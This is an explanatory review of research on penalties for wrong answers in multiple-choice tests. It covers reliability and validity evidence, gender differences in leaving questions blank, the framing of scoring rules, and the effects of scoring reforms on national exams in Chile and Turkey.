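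Boldness complicates the evidence on reliability too. A cautious person tends to be cautious throughout a test, so differences in caution make scores more consistent without making them better measures of knowledge. Consider an invented test on which knowledge accounts for 66 units of the variance in number-right scores and luck for 34. Its reliability is 0.66. Suppose that caution is unrelated to knowledge, and compare two possible effects of a penalty:

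| | Knowledge | Caution | Luck | Reliability | Correlation with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 66 | 0 | 34 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Penalty, caution varies little | 66 | 5 | 25 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Penalty, caution varies a lot | 66 | 19 | 30 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The penalty raises reliability equally in both cases, but in the second it makes the scores worse measures of knowledge. Higher reliability alone therefore does not show that formula scoring works.

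### Tests with and without a "don't know" option

Muijtjens, Van Mameren and colleagues (1999), in *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores*, came close to carrying out Lord's thought experiment. Medical students at Maastricht University took true-false tests at the end of a second-year and a third-year module. They answered each question with "true", "false" or "don't know". They then went back and replaced every "don't know" with "true" or "false", so each student produced both of Lord's answer sheets.

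The replacement answers were right 4.5 percentage points more often than chance on one test and 5.9 points more often on the other, so Lord's assumption was slightly wrong for these students. The "don't know" option lowered the average score (right minus wrong answers) by 2.5% and 3.4%. The standard deviation of the scores was 11%, so the average student lost roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. Students who were less willing to guess lost more.

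Reliability was nevertheless higher with formula scoring, at 0.72 against 0.66 on the first test and 0.74 against 0.66 on the second. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the number-right versions would have needed about 32% and 47% more questions to be as reliable. The advantage was smaller on questions close to the core content of the modules, at 0.81 against 0.77 and 0.75 against 0.70.

*The don't know option in progress testing* (Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomized experiment with 337 radiology residents, nearly 90% of those in training in the Netherlands. The researchers split a regular test of 200 true-false questions into halves. Each resident took one half with formula scoring and then the other with number-right scoring, and the two groups took the halves in opposite order.

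Average reliability was 0.74 with formula scoring and 0.62 with number-right scoring. Formula scoring was more reliable in nine of ten comparisons, which covered five training years and both halves of the test. In those nine, the number-right version would have needed between 33 and 230 more questions, in addition to its existing 100 or so, to be as reliable. Everyone took the formula-scored half first and wasn't used to the number-right format, so tiredness or unfamiliarity may have contributed to the difference.

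Ravesloot and colleagues also tried to measure the bias. After they accounted for training length, gender and group, number-right scores explained 27% of the variance in formula scores, and the use of "don't know" explained another 8%. Among residents with similar training and number-right scores, those who chose "don't know" on 10% more of the questions had formula scores about 2.5 to 4 percentage points lower. More knowledgeable residents lost slightly more, perhaps because they had more partial knowledge that they left unused.

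The 8% probably overstates the effect of caution. A number-right score with a reliability of 0.62 is a rough measure of knowledge, so some of the 8% explained by "don't know" answers may reflect real differences in knowledge that the score missed. Ravesloot and colleagues add that the effect of caution isn't a flaw if the examiner also wants to test whether doctors recognize the limits of their knowledge.

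Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, found the opposite. They gave 298 students from four Dutch medical schools two 100-question tests, one under each rule, and alternated which rule came first. Number-right scoring was more reliable than formula scoring on both tests (0.80 versus 0.73 on one test and 0.82 versus 0.77 on the other). Formula scoring also produced about three times as many faulty questions, for example because students who answered wrongly had higher average ability than those who answered correctly.

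The difference may come partly from the analysis. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues estimated ability with a Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory, instead of using ordinary formula scores. For the formula-scored tests, the model ranked a right answer first, "don't know" second, and wrong answers below that, with larger penalties ranked lower. They also removed the faulty questions before calculating these reliabilities. If they removed them separately from each version, the formula-scored tests were 10 to 14 questions shorter, which would account for about a third to a half of the difference.

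*Evidence-based decision about test scoring rules in clinical anatomy multiple-choice examinations* compares 245 examinees under number-right scoring with 53 under formula scoring. Reliability was 0.7 under number-right scoring and 0.8 under formula scoring, but the difference was not statistically significant.

| Study | Formula scoring | Number-right scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Muijtjens and colleagues, first test | 0.72 | 0.66 |
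| Muijtjens and colleagues, second test | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Ravesloot and colleagues, average | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues, first test | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues, second test | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Clinical anatomy examinations | 0.8 | 0.7 |

### Evidence on validity

Validity is harder to study because researchers need a separate measure of what people know. The anatomy study used a practical examination, whose scores correlated 0.72 with formula scores and 0.66 with number-right scores. The formula-scored group had only 53 people, so the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.83, and the comparison is weak evidence about which scoring method is more valid.

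Çoban and Demirtaşlı (2017), in *The effect of test instruction and risk taking tendency on psychometric properties*, found a result in the other direction. They gave a 24-question test to 220 students at Ankara University, in four groups of 55. One group was told there would be no penalty, another that four wrong answers would cancel one right answer, a third that five blanks would count as one right answer, and the last that each wrong answer would cancel one right answer. Validity was highest in the group told there would be no penalty. Students' general willingness to take risks, measured with a questionnaire about matters such as traffic and smoking, mostly made no significant difference to their scores.

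On reliability, Çoban and Demirtaşlı also cite four earlier works that favour the correction (one of them, Lord's 1975 paper, is a theoretical argument), two that found it harmful and four that found no change. On validity, they cite one in favour, one against and three that found no change. These counts don't account for the size or quality of the studies, but they give little reason to expect a large effect.

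Reviewers have reached similar conclusions for decades. In 1952 Freeman judged that telling people to guess or not to guess had an "indeterminate" effect on validity. Diamond and Evans reviewed the research in 1973 and, according to Frary, reported a wide range of seemingly contradictory results and found methodological deficiencies in the studies. Frary himself concluded in 1988 that the benefits and harms of formula scoring had generally been minimal. In his 1982 simulation of tests of moderate difficulty without time pressure, formula scoring showed no discernible advantage in reliability or validity.

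In *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, the most extensive recent review, Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023) found 21 scoring methods in 258 sources, with marks for a single question ranging from −3 to +1. They calculated that someone who knows half the material on a test of five-option questions would have an expected score of anywhere from −60% to 92%, depending on the method. This range matters a great deal for setting pass marks, but it doesn't show which method is more accurate, because the calculation assumes that nobody omits a question. Under every method, the expected score rose in a straight line with knowledge.

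### Why the results conflict

Formula scoring can prevent blind guesses only where people would otherwise make them. Frary notes that if few people are totally ignorant about the questions, test takers guess about as much under either rule. This probably explains why the advantage in Maastricht shrank on core content. The advantage may be larger on progress tests, where beginners leave many questions unanswered. First-year radiology residents chose "don't know" on about 60% of the questions, and Ravesloot and colleagues cite a Canadian medical school where first-year students answered only about 20%.

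The subject of the test also matters. Andrà and Magnano analysed number-right tests taken by students entering the University of Turin, using statistical models with and without a built-in 25% chance of guessing correctly on four-option questions. Including that chance lowered the reliability of the estimates for two sets of mathematics questions (from 0.954 to 0.944 and from 0.930 to 0.915), but raised it for questions on Italian vocabulary and grammar (from 0.957 to 0.979). People who make a mistake in a calculation often find their wrong answer among the options, so they don't need to guess, and a penalty would have less luck to remove from their scores.

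The number of options could be another reason. A blind guess adds twice as much noise on a true-false question as on a five-option question, relative to the difference between knowing and not knowing the answer. This suggests that formula scoring could raise reliability more on true-false tests, although Ravesloot and colleagues expect a similar effect for both kinds of question. Both studies in which formula scoring clearly raised reliability used true-false questions.

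When a test has a time limit, formula scoring can make scores more or less accurate. On a test that few people finish, number-right scoring rewards anyone who fills in the remaining answers at random in the last minute, and formula scoring removes the reason to do so. But formula scoring can slow down people who agonize over whether they know enough to guess. According to Frary, those who don't reach the last questions as a result lose marks they could have earned, and if those questions cover important material, their scores no longer reflect their knowledge of it.

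Finally, the results depend on whether people follow the directions. If they guess blindly anyway, formula scores are about as noisy as number-right scores. If they are too cautious, luck affects their scores less, but the scores become more biased. Formula scoring has the full advantage Lord described only when people skip exactly the questions on which they would do no better than chance. The Maastricht students came fairly close to doing this, but still lost marks by skipping questions.

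Frary therefore recommends considering formula scoring mainly for highly speeded tests and for very difficult tests with low pass marks, such as some selection tests for jobs or courses. Even then, he wants examiners to check first that it produces a meaningful improvement, and to find out how many people skip questions they should have answered because of it. For classroom tests and most professional licensing exams, where people should know most of the material, he recommends number-right scoring.

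## Experiments on who leaves questions blank

When a test penalizes wrong answers, people lose marks by skipping questions they could have answered, and researchers have long suspected that women do this more than men. Swineford reported in 1941 that boys were more willing than girls to gamble on test answers, and later records from mathematics tests showed that girls left more questions blank. Such records can't show whether a girl left a question blank because of the penalty, because she knew less, or because she ran out of time. Experimenters can separate these reasons by changing the scoring rule while keeping the questions comparable.

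### A laboratory test with history questions

Baldiga (2012), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave 406 people, about two-thirds of them students, a test of 20 history questions in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. The questions came from practice papers for the SAT II, American subject exams for college applicants, and Baldiga removed one wrong option from each, leaving four. A right answer earned 1 point and a blank earned nothing. A wrong answer lost nothing for 102 participants and a quarter of a point for the other 304. This penalty was smaller than the third of a point that formula scoring would have deducted, so even participants who faced it gained 1/16 of a point on average from a blind guess. Anyone who wanted the highest expected score should therefore have answered every question.

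After the test, participants accepted or declined 20 gambles with stated chances of winning and the same gains and losses as the test questions. Then they saw the history questions again and had to answer them all. They also stated how likely each answer was to be right, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. Baldiga therefore had separate measures of each person's knowledge, confidence and willingness to take risks.

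Without a penalty, all but one participant answered every question. With the quarter-point penalty, men skipped an average of 1.57 questions and women skipped 2.84.

Women skipped more questions than men who knew just as much, so differences in knowledge don't explain the gap, although men did get slightly more right when everyone had to answer (12.7 against 11.9). Confidence doesn't explain it either, because men and women who did equally well gave similar estimates of their chances of being right.

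Attitudes to risk explain part of the gap between men and women. On average, the riskiest gamble that men accepted had a 39% chance of winning, compared with 43% for women. (In the loss-aversion model, these thresholds correspond to weighing losses about 2.6 times as heavily as gains for men and about 3 times for women.) Among people with the same knowledge and confidence, women were 5.8 percentage points more likely than men to skip a question. Also accounting for the gambles reduced this to 3.9 points. The journal version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014) attributes less than half of the gap to risk preferences.

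That share may be too low, because the gambles were a rough measure. About a quarter of the participants who faced a penalty were inconsistent, accepting one gamble but declining a safer one. People were also bolder on the test than in the gambles. About 65% of men and 80% of women declined a gamble with a 30% chance of winning, but when they were about 30% sure of an answer, both groups answered more than half the time. Baldiga suggests other reasons for the remaining gap, such as women minding wrong answers more and men minding missed opportunities more, but the experiment didn't test them.

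When participants later had to answer the questions they had skipped, they got 39% right. Each blank had therefore cost them about 0.24 points on average:

0.39 × 1 − 0.61 × 1/4 ≈ 0.24

Women scored 0.47 points lower than men with the same knowledge, which is about a tenth of a standard deviation on this 20-question test. This gap put them nearly five places lower in rankings of about 150 people. Differences in the number of questions left blank accounted for about 0.3 of the 0.47 points, and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance.

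Baldiga controlled the penalty and measured knowledge separately, so the experiment is good evidence that a small penalty can lower women's scores relative to those of equally knowledgeable men. It is weaker evidence about how much this matters in real exams. Participants earned 50 cents per point if the computer picked the test for payment, so a blank cost them about 12 cents. They had no time limit, and most had not prepared for the test.

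In some sessions, Baldiga tried to make the test feel more like a real exam by describing the SAT II and converting scores to its 800-point scale. When wrong answers were penalized, this reduced the average number of blanks from 2.9 to 1.6. Men and women both skipped fewer questions, and the gap between them didn't change significantly. One possible reason for the drop in blanks is that the description reminded people of the usual SAT advice to guess after eliminating an option.

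Baldiga also tested 19 men and 33 women with a full-point penalty, which raises the answering threshold to 50%. Women skipped 1.5 questions on average and men skipped 3.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These women also skipped fewer questions than women facing the quarter-point penalty, which is hard to explain. Baldiga stopped this part for lack of money, so it provides little evidence about whether a severe penalty would remove the gap.

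In a pilot study with 66 other people, there was no penalty for wrong answers or payment for right ones, but participants could mark an answer as "I don't know, but my guess is". Women did this on an average of 6.4 of 25 questions and men on 3.4. Men got about two more questions right than women when only firm answers counted, but less than one more when guesses were included. Giving people a visible way to admit doubt may therefore be enough to produce a gap. Baldiga cites a similar finding by Mondak and Anderson, who attributed 20 to 40% of men's apparent advantage in surveys of political knowledge to their greater readiness to give uninformed answers.

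### A mathematics contest that rewarded blanks

For *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019) worked with the organizers of an annual mathematics contest in Madrid for pupils aged 10 to 17. They studied 9,906 tests from 2016 to 2018, two-thirds of them taken by boys. Each test had 25 five-option questions, with 5 points for a right answer and none for a wrong one. A blank earned nothing on the first 13 questions and 1 point on the last 12. On the last 12, answering therefore raised a pupil's expected score only if the chance of being right was above 20%, the same threshold as under a quarter-point penalty when right answers earn 1 point.

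On the first 13 questions, boys left an average of 0.53 blank and girls 0.86, although nobody could gain from a blank. On the last 12, where a blank earned a point, boys left 4.51 blank and girls 5.40. The gap was 0.17 standard deviations on the first part and 0.14 standard deviations larger on the second.

| Average number of blanks | Men or boys | Women or girls |
|---|---|---|
| Baldiga, 20 questions, no penalty | almost none | almost none |
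| Baldiga, quarter-point penalty | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Baldiga, quarter-point penalty, presented as an SAT II | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Baldiga, full-point penalty (52 people) | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 13 questions, no reward for a blank | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 12 questions, reward for a blank | 4.5 | 5.4 |

After accounting for school mathematics grades, girls scored about 0.21 standard deviations lower than boys on the first part, and the reward for blanks widened this gap by about 0.05. Girls ranked about 51 places lower on the first part and lost roughly 10 more places on the second, in age groups of up to about 1,000 contestants. The scoring rule had a small effect of about half a point out of 60, or roughly a sixth of the total gap in scores on the second part.

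The design's main weakness is that everyone answered the two parts in the same order, so girls might have fallen behind in the second for another reason, such as tiring sooner. Iriberri and Rey-Biel checked this with the contests of 2013 to 2015, in which the same rule applied throughout. Girls did not fall behind in the second half in any of those years, and in 2015 they did slightly better there. Confusion about the rule doesn't seem to explain the result either. Among pupils who correctly left no blanks on the first part, the reward widened the gap in blanks even more, by 0.33 standard deviations.

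The reward widened the gap in blanks between boys and girls by 0.26 standard deviations among pupils who did well on the first part, but had no clear effect on the gap among those who did badly on it. Weaker boys and girls both left many blanks, while more of the strong boys answered every question. The effect also seemed to grow with age, from 0.02 standard deviations at ages 10 and 11 to 0.24 at 16 and 17, though the evidence for this is weaker.

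In a questionnaire after the 2017 and 2018 contests, girls reported less confidence in their mathematics and more caution about answering. Iriberri and Rey-Biel conclude that risk aversion explains most of the difference in how boys and girls reacted to the reward. But they measured risk aversion by asking pupils when they had answered questions in the part with the reward, with choices from "when I was absolutely sure" to "always". This comes close to asking pupils to describe the behaviour that risk aversion is supposed to explain, which makes the finding less informative. Baldiga's gambles are better evidence because they measured attitudes to risk separately from the test.

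The journal version of *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls* (2021) recommends scoring wrong answers and blanks the same. This would remove the extra loss that the reward caused, but perhaps not the whole gap, since girls also left more blanks on the first part. Baldiga describes a similar result from Jerusalem, where Ben-Shakhar and Sinai found that girls skipped more questions than boys even with no penalty and explicit instructions to guess. Other formats may also avoid the problem. *Assessing engineering students with multiple choice exams* (2017) cites life sciences research in which marking students on the options they eliminated introduced no gender bias.

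### A university exam where the penalty did not harm women

Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, found no such harm in a field experiment with more than 500 undergraduates at a large Spanish university. The students' microeconomics final exam had one part with penalties for wrong answers and one without. Each student randomly received one of several versions of the exam, which varied the questions that carried the penalty. This avoids the main weakness of the Madrid study, because it separates the effect of the penalty from the difficulty and position of particular questions.

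Women scored higher than men on both parts, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected whether students answered, but not their overall scores. High-ability students did relatively better under the penalty, and more of them were women.

Iriberri and Rey-Biel report that women in this exam also left more questions blank than men when wrong answers carried a penalty. The disagreement is therefore about how leaving those questions blank affected scores.

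### What could explain the difference

Baldiga compared women with men who knew equally much, while Perrone and Funk asked how women as a group fared in a class where they were ahead. Both results can be true. Suppose that on an exam of 100 five-option questions, women would get 70 right and men 65 if everyone answered everything. Without a penalty, women lead by 5 marks. With a quarter-point penalty, the scores are 62.5 and 56.25, and the lead grows to 6.25 marks because men have more wrong answers. If each woman then skips four questions she could have answered, and loses the 0.24 marks per question that Baldiga found, her score falls by about a mark. Women still lead by about 5.3 marks, which is more than they did without the penalty.

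A comparison in raw marks can therefore understate how many marks women lose by leaving questions blank if they know more than men, and overstate it if they know less. Iriberri and Rey-Biel avoid the problem by measuring scores on each part in standard deviations.

Study size also matters. Iriberri and Rey-Biel estimated the effect on girls' scores with a standard error of about 0.02 standard deviations. A similar study with 500 students would have a standard error of about 0.09, so it could easily miss an effect of 0.05 or even estimate one in the opposite direction. Perrone and Funk's result is good evidence against a large harm to women in that class, but it can't rule out a small one.

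The course itself is an unlikely explanation, because women in microeconomics can lose marks by leaving questions blank. Riukula (2023), in *Gender differences in multiple-choice questions and the risk of losing points*, analysed six years of a Finnish university's microeconomics course, which also penalized wrong answers. Women left more multiple-choice questions blank on the second midterm than men who had done equally well on the first, and lost points as a result. The study was not an experiment, so it can't show what would have happened without the penalty.

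Ability doesn't consistently explain the results either. High-ability students did relatively well under the penalty in the Spanish exam, but in the Madrid contest the reward widened the gap only among the stronger pupils. In Baldiga's experiment, women at top American universities skipped about two more questions than men in the plain version of the test.

How unsure students are may matter more than how able they are. Caution changes a decision only when the chance of being right is near the answering threshold. A cautious student who has mastered a course can still leave few blanks, but even strong pupils can be unsure in a contest. In Madrid, the average pupil got fewer than 6 of the first 13 questions right. *Guessing and Gender Bias in Multiple-Choice Quizzes with Negative Marking* (University of Sussex, 2024) offers some support from a set of course quizzes. Women scored significantly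 lower than men and left more blanks on only one quiz, the one where students seemed least certain. The pattern rests on a single quiz and the study was not an experiment, so it could be due to chance.

The stakes also differed: a few dollars in Baldiga's laboratory, prizes and prestige in Madrid, and a course grade in Spain. With higher stakes, people may calculate more carefully or become more cautious. None of these experiments varied the stakes alone, so they can't show which happens. Evidence on high-stakes exams has to come mostly from elsewhere, such as Chile's decision to drop the penalty from its university entrance exam.

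### Penalties, rewards and the wording of the rule

Baldiga penalized wrong answers, while Iriberri and Rey-Biel rewarded blanks. Even with the same threshold for answering, the two rules are equivalent only for risk-neutral people. In *Do Students Behave Rationally in Multiple Choice Tests?*, Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2013) tested whether this affects what students do.

On a five-option question, a right answer scores 1.25 marks more than a wrong one in the penalty version and 1 mark more in the reward version, so answering is a slightly bigger gamble under the penalty. A risk-averse student may leave more blanks for that reason alone, even without any special dislike of losing marks. By this reasoning, the Madrid contest used the version less likely to produce blanks.

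An examiner can word a rule as a penalty and still give every answer sheet the same total as under the reward version. One way is to start everyone with 0.2 marks per question, then add 0.8 for each right answer, subtract 0.2 for each wrong one and change nothing for blanks. The two versions then differ only in their wording, or framing.

Espinosa and Gardeazabal used this idea to compare three scoring rules in a field experiment. Two of the rules were equivalent for everyone but framed differently, and the third had the same framing as one of them but was not equivalent. Any effect of framing should make the number of blanks differ between the two equivalent rules, while any effect of risk aversion should make it differ between the two rules with the same framing. They found that risk aversion, not framing, explained the differences in behaviour. The earlier version of the work, *On the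 strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules*, adds that the number of blanks also depended on students' knowledge and gender.

The design separates two explanations that earlier experiments had mixed together, but it can't show exactly what students were averse to. Since risk aversion about the total mark should have little effect on a single question, students may have been treating each question as a separate gamble. The experiment compared a rule with gains and losses to one with only gains, so it didn't test a rule under which every outcome looks like a loss.

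A field experiment at the University of the Balearic Islands tested this with 537 students taking midterm exams worth 20 to 33% of their course grade. Half read ordinary instructions. For example, they were told that a right answer would add 5 marks out of 100, a wrong answer would subtract 1.25 and a blank would change nothing. The other half were told that they would start with 100 marks and lose 6.25 for a wrong answer, 5 for a blank and nothing for a right answer. A student with 16 right answers, 3 blanks and 1 wrong answer gets 78.75 under either set of instructions.

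In theory, the second wording should make loss-averse students bolder. A blank is now a certain loss of 5 marks, and an answer risks a loss of 6.25 with probability 1 − p. For a student with loss-aversion factor λ, answering is better when

λ × 6.25 × (1 − p) < λ × 5

The λ on each side cancels, which leaves p > 20%. Under the ordinary wording, someone with λ = 2 would answer only if p were above 33%. Prospect theory predicts that test-takers will be even more willing to answer when all their options are losses, because people tend to take risks in that situation.

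Students who read the loss wording left 18 to 20% fewer questions blank, a drop from roughly 13.5% of questions to 11%. The effect looked larger for women, but the difference between the sexes could have been due to chance.

Scores did not rise, however, perhaps partly because there was little to gain. A reduction of 2.5 percentage points is half a question on a 20-question test, and if each extra answer was worth 0.24 points, as in Baldiga's experiment, the average score would have risen by only about 0.1 points out of 20. But students who read the loss wording did worse on questions that almost everyone answered under both wordings, so the new instructions may have hurt their performance. Anxiety about losing marks could explain this, as could the effort of understanding an unfamiliar rule, which students first saw five minutes before the exam. The experiment can't distinguish between these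 explanations or show whether the harm would fade with practice.

The experiment doesn't clearly show that loss aversion causes blanks, either. If loss aversion caused them, wording the rule entirely in gains should also have reduced them, but Espinosa and Gardeazabal found no such effect. In a follow-up survey of 166 of the Balearic students, the loss wording reduced blanks more among more risk-averse students, but not clearly more among more loss-averse ones. That fits the idea that cautious people take more risks when every option is a loss, though the sample was small and the two traits are hard to measure separately.

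## Evidence from national exam records in Chile, Turkey and Spain

Leaving a question blank cost about 12 cents in Baldiga's laboratory, but on a national entrance exam it can keep someone from a place at university or the career they wanted. Many candidates prepare for these exams for months or years. Exam records therefore show how people respond to a penalty when a lot depends on it, and they cover far more people than any experiment. But nobody assigns the scoring rule at random, so researchers have to wait for a reform or use a model to work out what would have happened without the penalty.

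### Chile removes the penalty

Applicants to Chilean universities used to take the PSU, a set of multiple-choice tests in language, mathematics, and either science or social science. Students lost a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, so a blind guess gained nothing on average. The testing company Pearson audited the PSU and recommended dropping the deduction. The universities' Council of Rectors (CRUCH) drew up a list of changes based on Pearson's report, and its *Council of Rectors presents PSU Admission 2015 results* mentions that these changes were still under way. CRUCH's *Weightings* announced the end of the penalty for the 2015 admission process, and students first took the test without it in December 2014.

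Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, used 2,646,550 exam records from before and after the penalty's removal to see whether the gap between men and women changed. A harder exam or a better-prepared year group should affect both sexes about equally, and so should have little effect on the gap.

*La brecha de género en los exámenes de acceso* ("The gender gap in entrance exams"), a summary by Sunyer (2023), reports that the gap between women and men in skipped questions fell by 70%. Some of this fall was almost inevitable, because the gap has to shrink as blanks disappear. The remaining 30% is more surprising, because it means that women still skipped more questions than men when wrong answers carried no penalty, as girls did in the first part of the Madrid contest.

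The gap in scores shrank much less, by 13%. Coffman and Klinowski found that it narrowed mainly among high performers, and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. They report no comparable narrowing in language, biology or physics. The physics result is surprising because the International Economic Association's *Gender and task rewards in exams* describes another admission exam where women left more questions blank than men in male-dominated subjects such as physics and mathematics. One guess is that the women who chose physics in Chile were unusually confident in it.

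### Why high scorers gain most

One reason is partial knowledge. Strong students can probably rule out several options on the questions they skip, so each blank costs them more.

Skipping questions can also hurt candidates who know nothing about them, because a lucky guesser may clear an admission cutoff. Suppose two equally able candidates have no idea about 16 five-option questions, each with a quarter-point deduction for a wrong answer. The cautious one skips them all and scores zero on them. The bold one guesses and also scores zero on average, but has about a one in five chance of gaining 2.25 points or more, and about a one in seven chance of losing 2.75 or more. If the cutoff for a popular degree is 2 points above what both would otherwise score, only the bold candidate can get in, and does so about a fifth of the time.

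Sunyer describes simulations of Spain's medical exam in which one group answers fewer questions than the other. That group's scores are less spread out, so its lowest scorers rank above the other group's lowest scorers and its highest scorers rank below the other group's highest, even if nobody can rule out any options.

Without a penalty, both sexes have good reason to guess, and the spread of women's scores becomes more like men's. Some of the narrowing of the gender gap among Chile's high performers may therefore have come from women making more lucky guesses. That is fairer to women, but it doesn't mean the test measures anyone's knowledge better. We can't tell from the change in the gap alone how much came from luck and how much from partial knowledge.

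### What else changed in Chile

Other things changed along with the penalty in December 2014. According to CRUCH's *Adjustments to upcoming University Selection Tests correspond to curricular adjustments*, that year's school leavers were the first to have spent all four years of secondary school under a curriculum introduced in 2009, and CRUCH adapted the tests to match. It also added trial questions to the mathematics test. In addition, 132 degree programmes gave more weight to applicants' class rank and 15 gave less, which could have changed how hard some applicants studied for the exam.

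None of this is likely to explain a 70% fall in the gap in blanks. A mistake a year earlier shows how strongly students responded to the rule itself. Staff at one test site in San Bernardo, near Santiago, wrongly told 439 students that the language test had no penalty. CRUCH's *Liceo de San Bernardo* reports that these students left significantly fewer questions blank. It compared them with past results for the area and the site, and with two classrooms in the same school that had received the correct instructions. CRUCH then marked the 439 papers without the deduction. It did not report results for men and women separately.

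The cause of the 13% fall in the score gap is less certain. The fall is small enough that new topics could have produced part of it if they suited women slightly better. But the new curriculum affected all the tests, and the gap narrowed in only some of them.

Competition might explain much of the remaining gap. *Gender gaps in Mathematics and Language* compared twin boys and girls in six year groups on the PSU and on a test taken two years earlier that had no consequences for them. In mathematics, the boys' lead was larger on the PSU. In language, girls led on the earlier test, but boys led on the PSU. School grades showed no such shift over the same two years. The study attributes the shift to competitive pressure, although the PSU's penalty could account for some of it in the years it applied. But competition can't easily explain what happened in 2014, because students competed for places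 both before and after the reform.

### Inferring caution from Turkish exam scores

Turkey had no such reform to study. Its university entrance exam, the ÖSS, had 180 five-option questions in 180 minutes, divided into four tests of 45. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost a quarter of a point. Only about a third of candidates got a university place.

Akyol and colleagues wanted to know how cautious the candidates were, but had no record of which questions each person had answered, only scores. They found a way to infer caution from how the scores were spaced. On a test of 45 questions, someone with R right answers and k blanks has 45 − R − k wrong answers, and so scores

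R − (45 − R − k)/4 = 1.25R + 0.25k − 11.25

People who answer every question have k = 0, so they can only score 45, 43.75, 42.5 and so on, in steps of 1.25. Leaving one question blank puts a person's score a quarter of a point away from the nearest of these values. If many people answer every question, these scores become much more common than the scores between them and appear as spikes in the distribution. The spikes are lower if most people skip a few questions.

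The spikes alone don't measure caution. A student who leaves five blanks lands on the same spikes as students who leave none, and someone who knows all the answers leaves no blanks however cautious they are. Akyol and colleagues therefore built a model of how students choose. In the model, a student gets an imperfect impression of how plausible each option is, and abler students get more informative impressions. The student uses these impressions to work out the chance that the best-looking option is right, and answers if this chance is above a personal cutoff. Akyol and colleagues then estimated the abilities and cutoffs that best reproduce the actual distribution of scores, letting the cutoff differ between men and women and between students with different expected scores.

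At median ability, the estimated cutoffs are 25% for men and 26% for women, compared with 20% for someone who maximizes expected marks. The researchers' VoxEU summary gives cutoffs of about 26% and 27% for high-ability students. In the loss-aversion model, students with these cutoffs weigh losses about 1.3 to 1.5 times as heavily as gains, much less than the 2.6 and 3 times implied by the gambles in Baldiga's experiment.

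Students with low expected scores were more willing to guess, which makes sense because candidates who expected to fall just short of the minimum score for a place had little to lose.

### Why the effect on Turkish women was small

Akyol and colleagues used the model to simulate the exam without a penalty. Men made up 55.9% of all candidates in their data but 60.1% of the top 5%. Without the penalty, men's share of the top 5% would fall to 59.8%. In the top 20%, the change would be only 0.1 percentage points. The researchers attribute about 10% of men's over-representation at the top to differences in attitudes to risk.

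The effect is small partly because men's and women's cutoffs are so close. A difference between 26% and 27% matters only on questions where the student's best option has a chance of being right that falls between those figures, and few do. Even then, little is at stake. At 26.5%, answering gains an average of

0.265 − 0.735/4 ≈ 0.08 points

In the simulations, higher penalties also had a benefit to weigh against this small harm, because they put more able students in the top groups. Raising the penalty from a quarter of a point to a full point improved accuracy about as much as lengthening the exam from 45 to 70 questions, and hardly changed the proportion of women among the top scorers. Akyol and colleagues therefore favour negative marking. But they describe the harm differently in two places, calling the effect of differences in risk aversion "negligible" in the VoxEU summary and the impact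 on the gender gap at top institutions "not trivial" in the working paper.

The same study challenges Tannenbaum's much larger 2012 estimate, which attributed about 40% of the gender gap on the American SAT to risk aversion. Tannenbaum compared how men and women responded to questions with different numbers of options. This method assumes that the number of options affects students of all abilities equally. When Akyol and colleagues simulated men and women who differed in ability but not in caution, Tannenbaum's method still found a difference in caution.

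Their own results also depend on assumptions. The results for an exam without a penalty are simulated, since nobody observed Turkish students taking one. The results for a full-point penalty extrapolate even further from behaviour under a quarter-point penalty. The candidates also had only a minute per question, so they may have left some questions blank for lack of time. And because the cutoff varies only with sex and ability, the model treats equally able women as equally cautious. It can show that women as a group lose little, but not how much an unusually timid person of either sex loses, which could be a good deal more.

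### Differences between subjects

Atwater and Saygin (2020) later studied the results of 10,000 randomly chosen applicants who took the ÖSS in 2008. Their early draft, *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess on High-Stakes Standardized Tests*, used two features of the exam. Students chose a track at secondary school, such as science and mathematics or social science, and the track determined how much each section counted towards their result. Each subject also had an easier and a harder section, usually with the same weight.

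Atwater and Saygin knew how many questions each person got right, got wrong and skipped in each section, but not which ones. They measured unwillingness to guess as

blanks / (blanks + wrong answers)

Someone with 6 blanks and 6 wrong answers scores 50%. The measure avoids treating people who know little as cautious merely because they leave many blanks, but it assumes that everyone who guesses has the same chance of being right. Suppose two students each skip 6 questions and guess on 9 others. If one gets 3 guesses right and the other gets 5, they score 50% and 60%, although they were equally willing to guess. If women guessed more successfully than men, the measure would make them look more cautious than they were.

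Women skipped significantly more questions than men on the quantitative track, but there was no significant difference on the other tracks. The published version, *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, reports that among quantitative students the gap was larger in mathematics and on harder questions, and reversed in literature.

A fixed dislike of risk doesn't easily explain that pattern. If women were just more risk averse, they should skip more questions in every subject, and the gap should be largest where a question counts most. But among quantitative students, Atwater and Saygin found similar gaps in science and social science, even though social science counted for much less. Women also skipped more than men in the harder mathematics section, even after accounting for questions left blank in the easier one.

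Confidence seems to be part of the explanation. In a survey, applicants had said which subjects they were good at. Men were more likely than women with the same number of right answers to say they were good at mathematics, science and social science, while women were more likely to say so about literature. Accounting for these opinions reduced the gender gap in blank answers, although confidence didn't explain the gap in Baldiga's history test. Puzzlingly, applicants who considered themselves good at mathematics guessed less in every section except literature.

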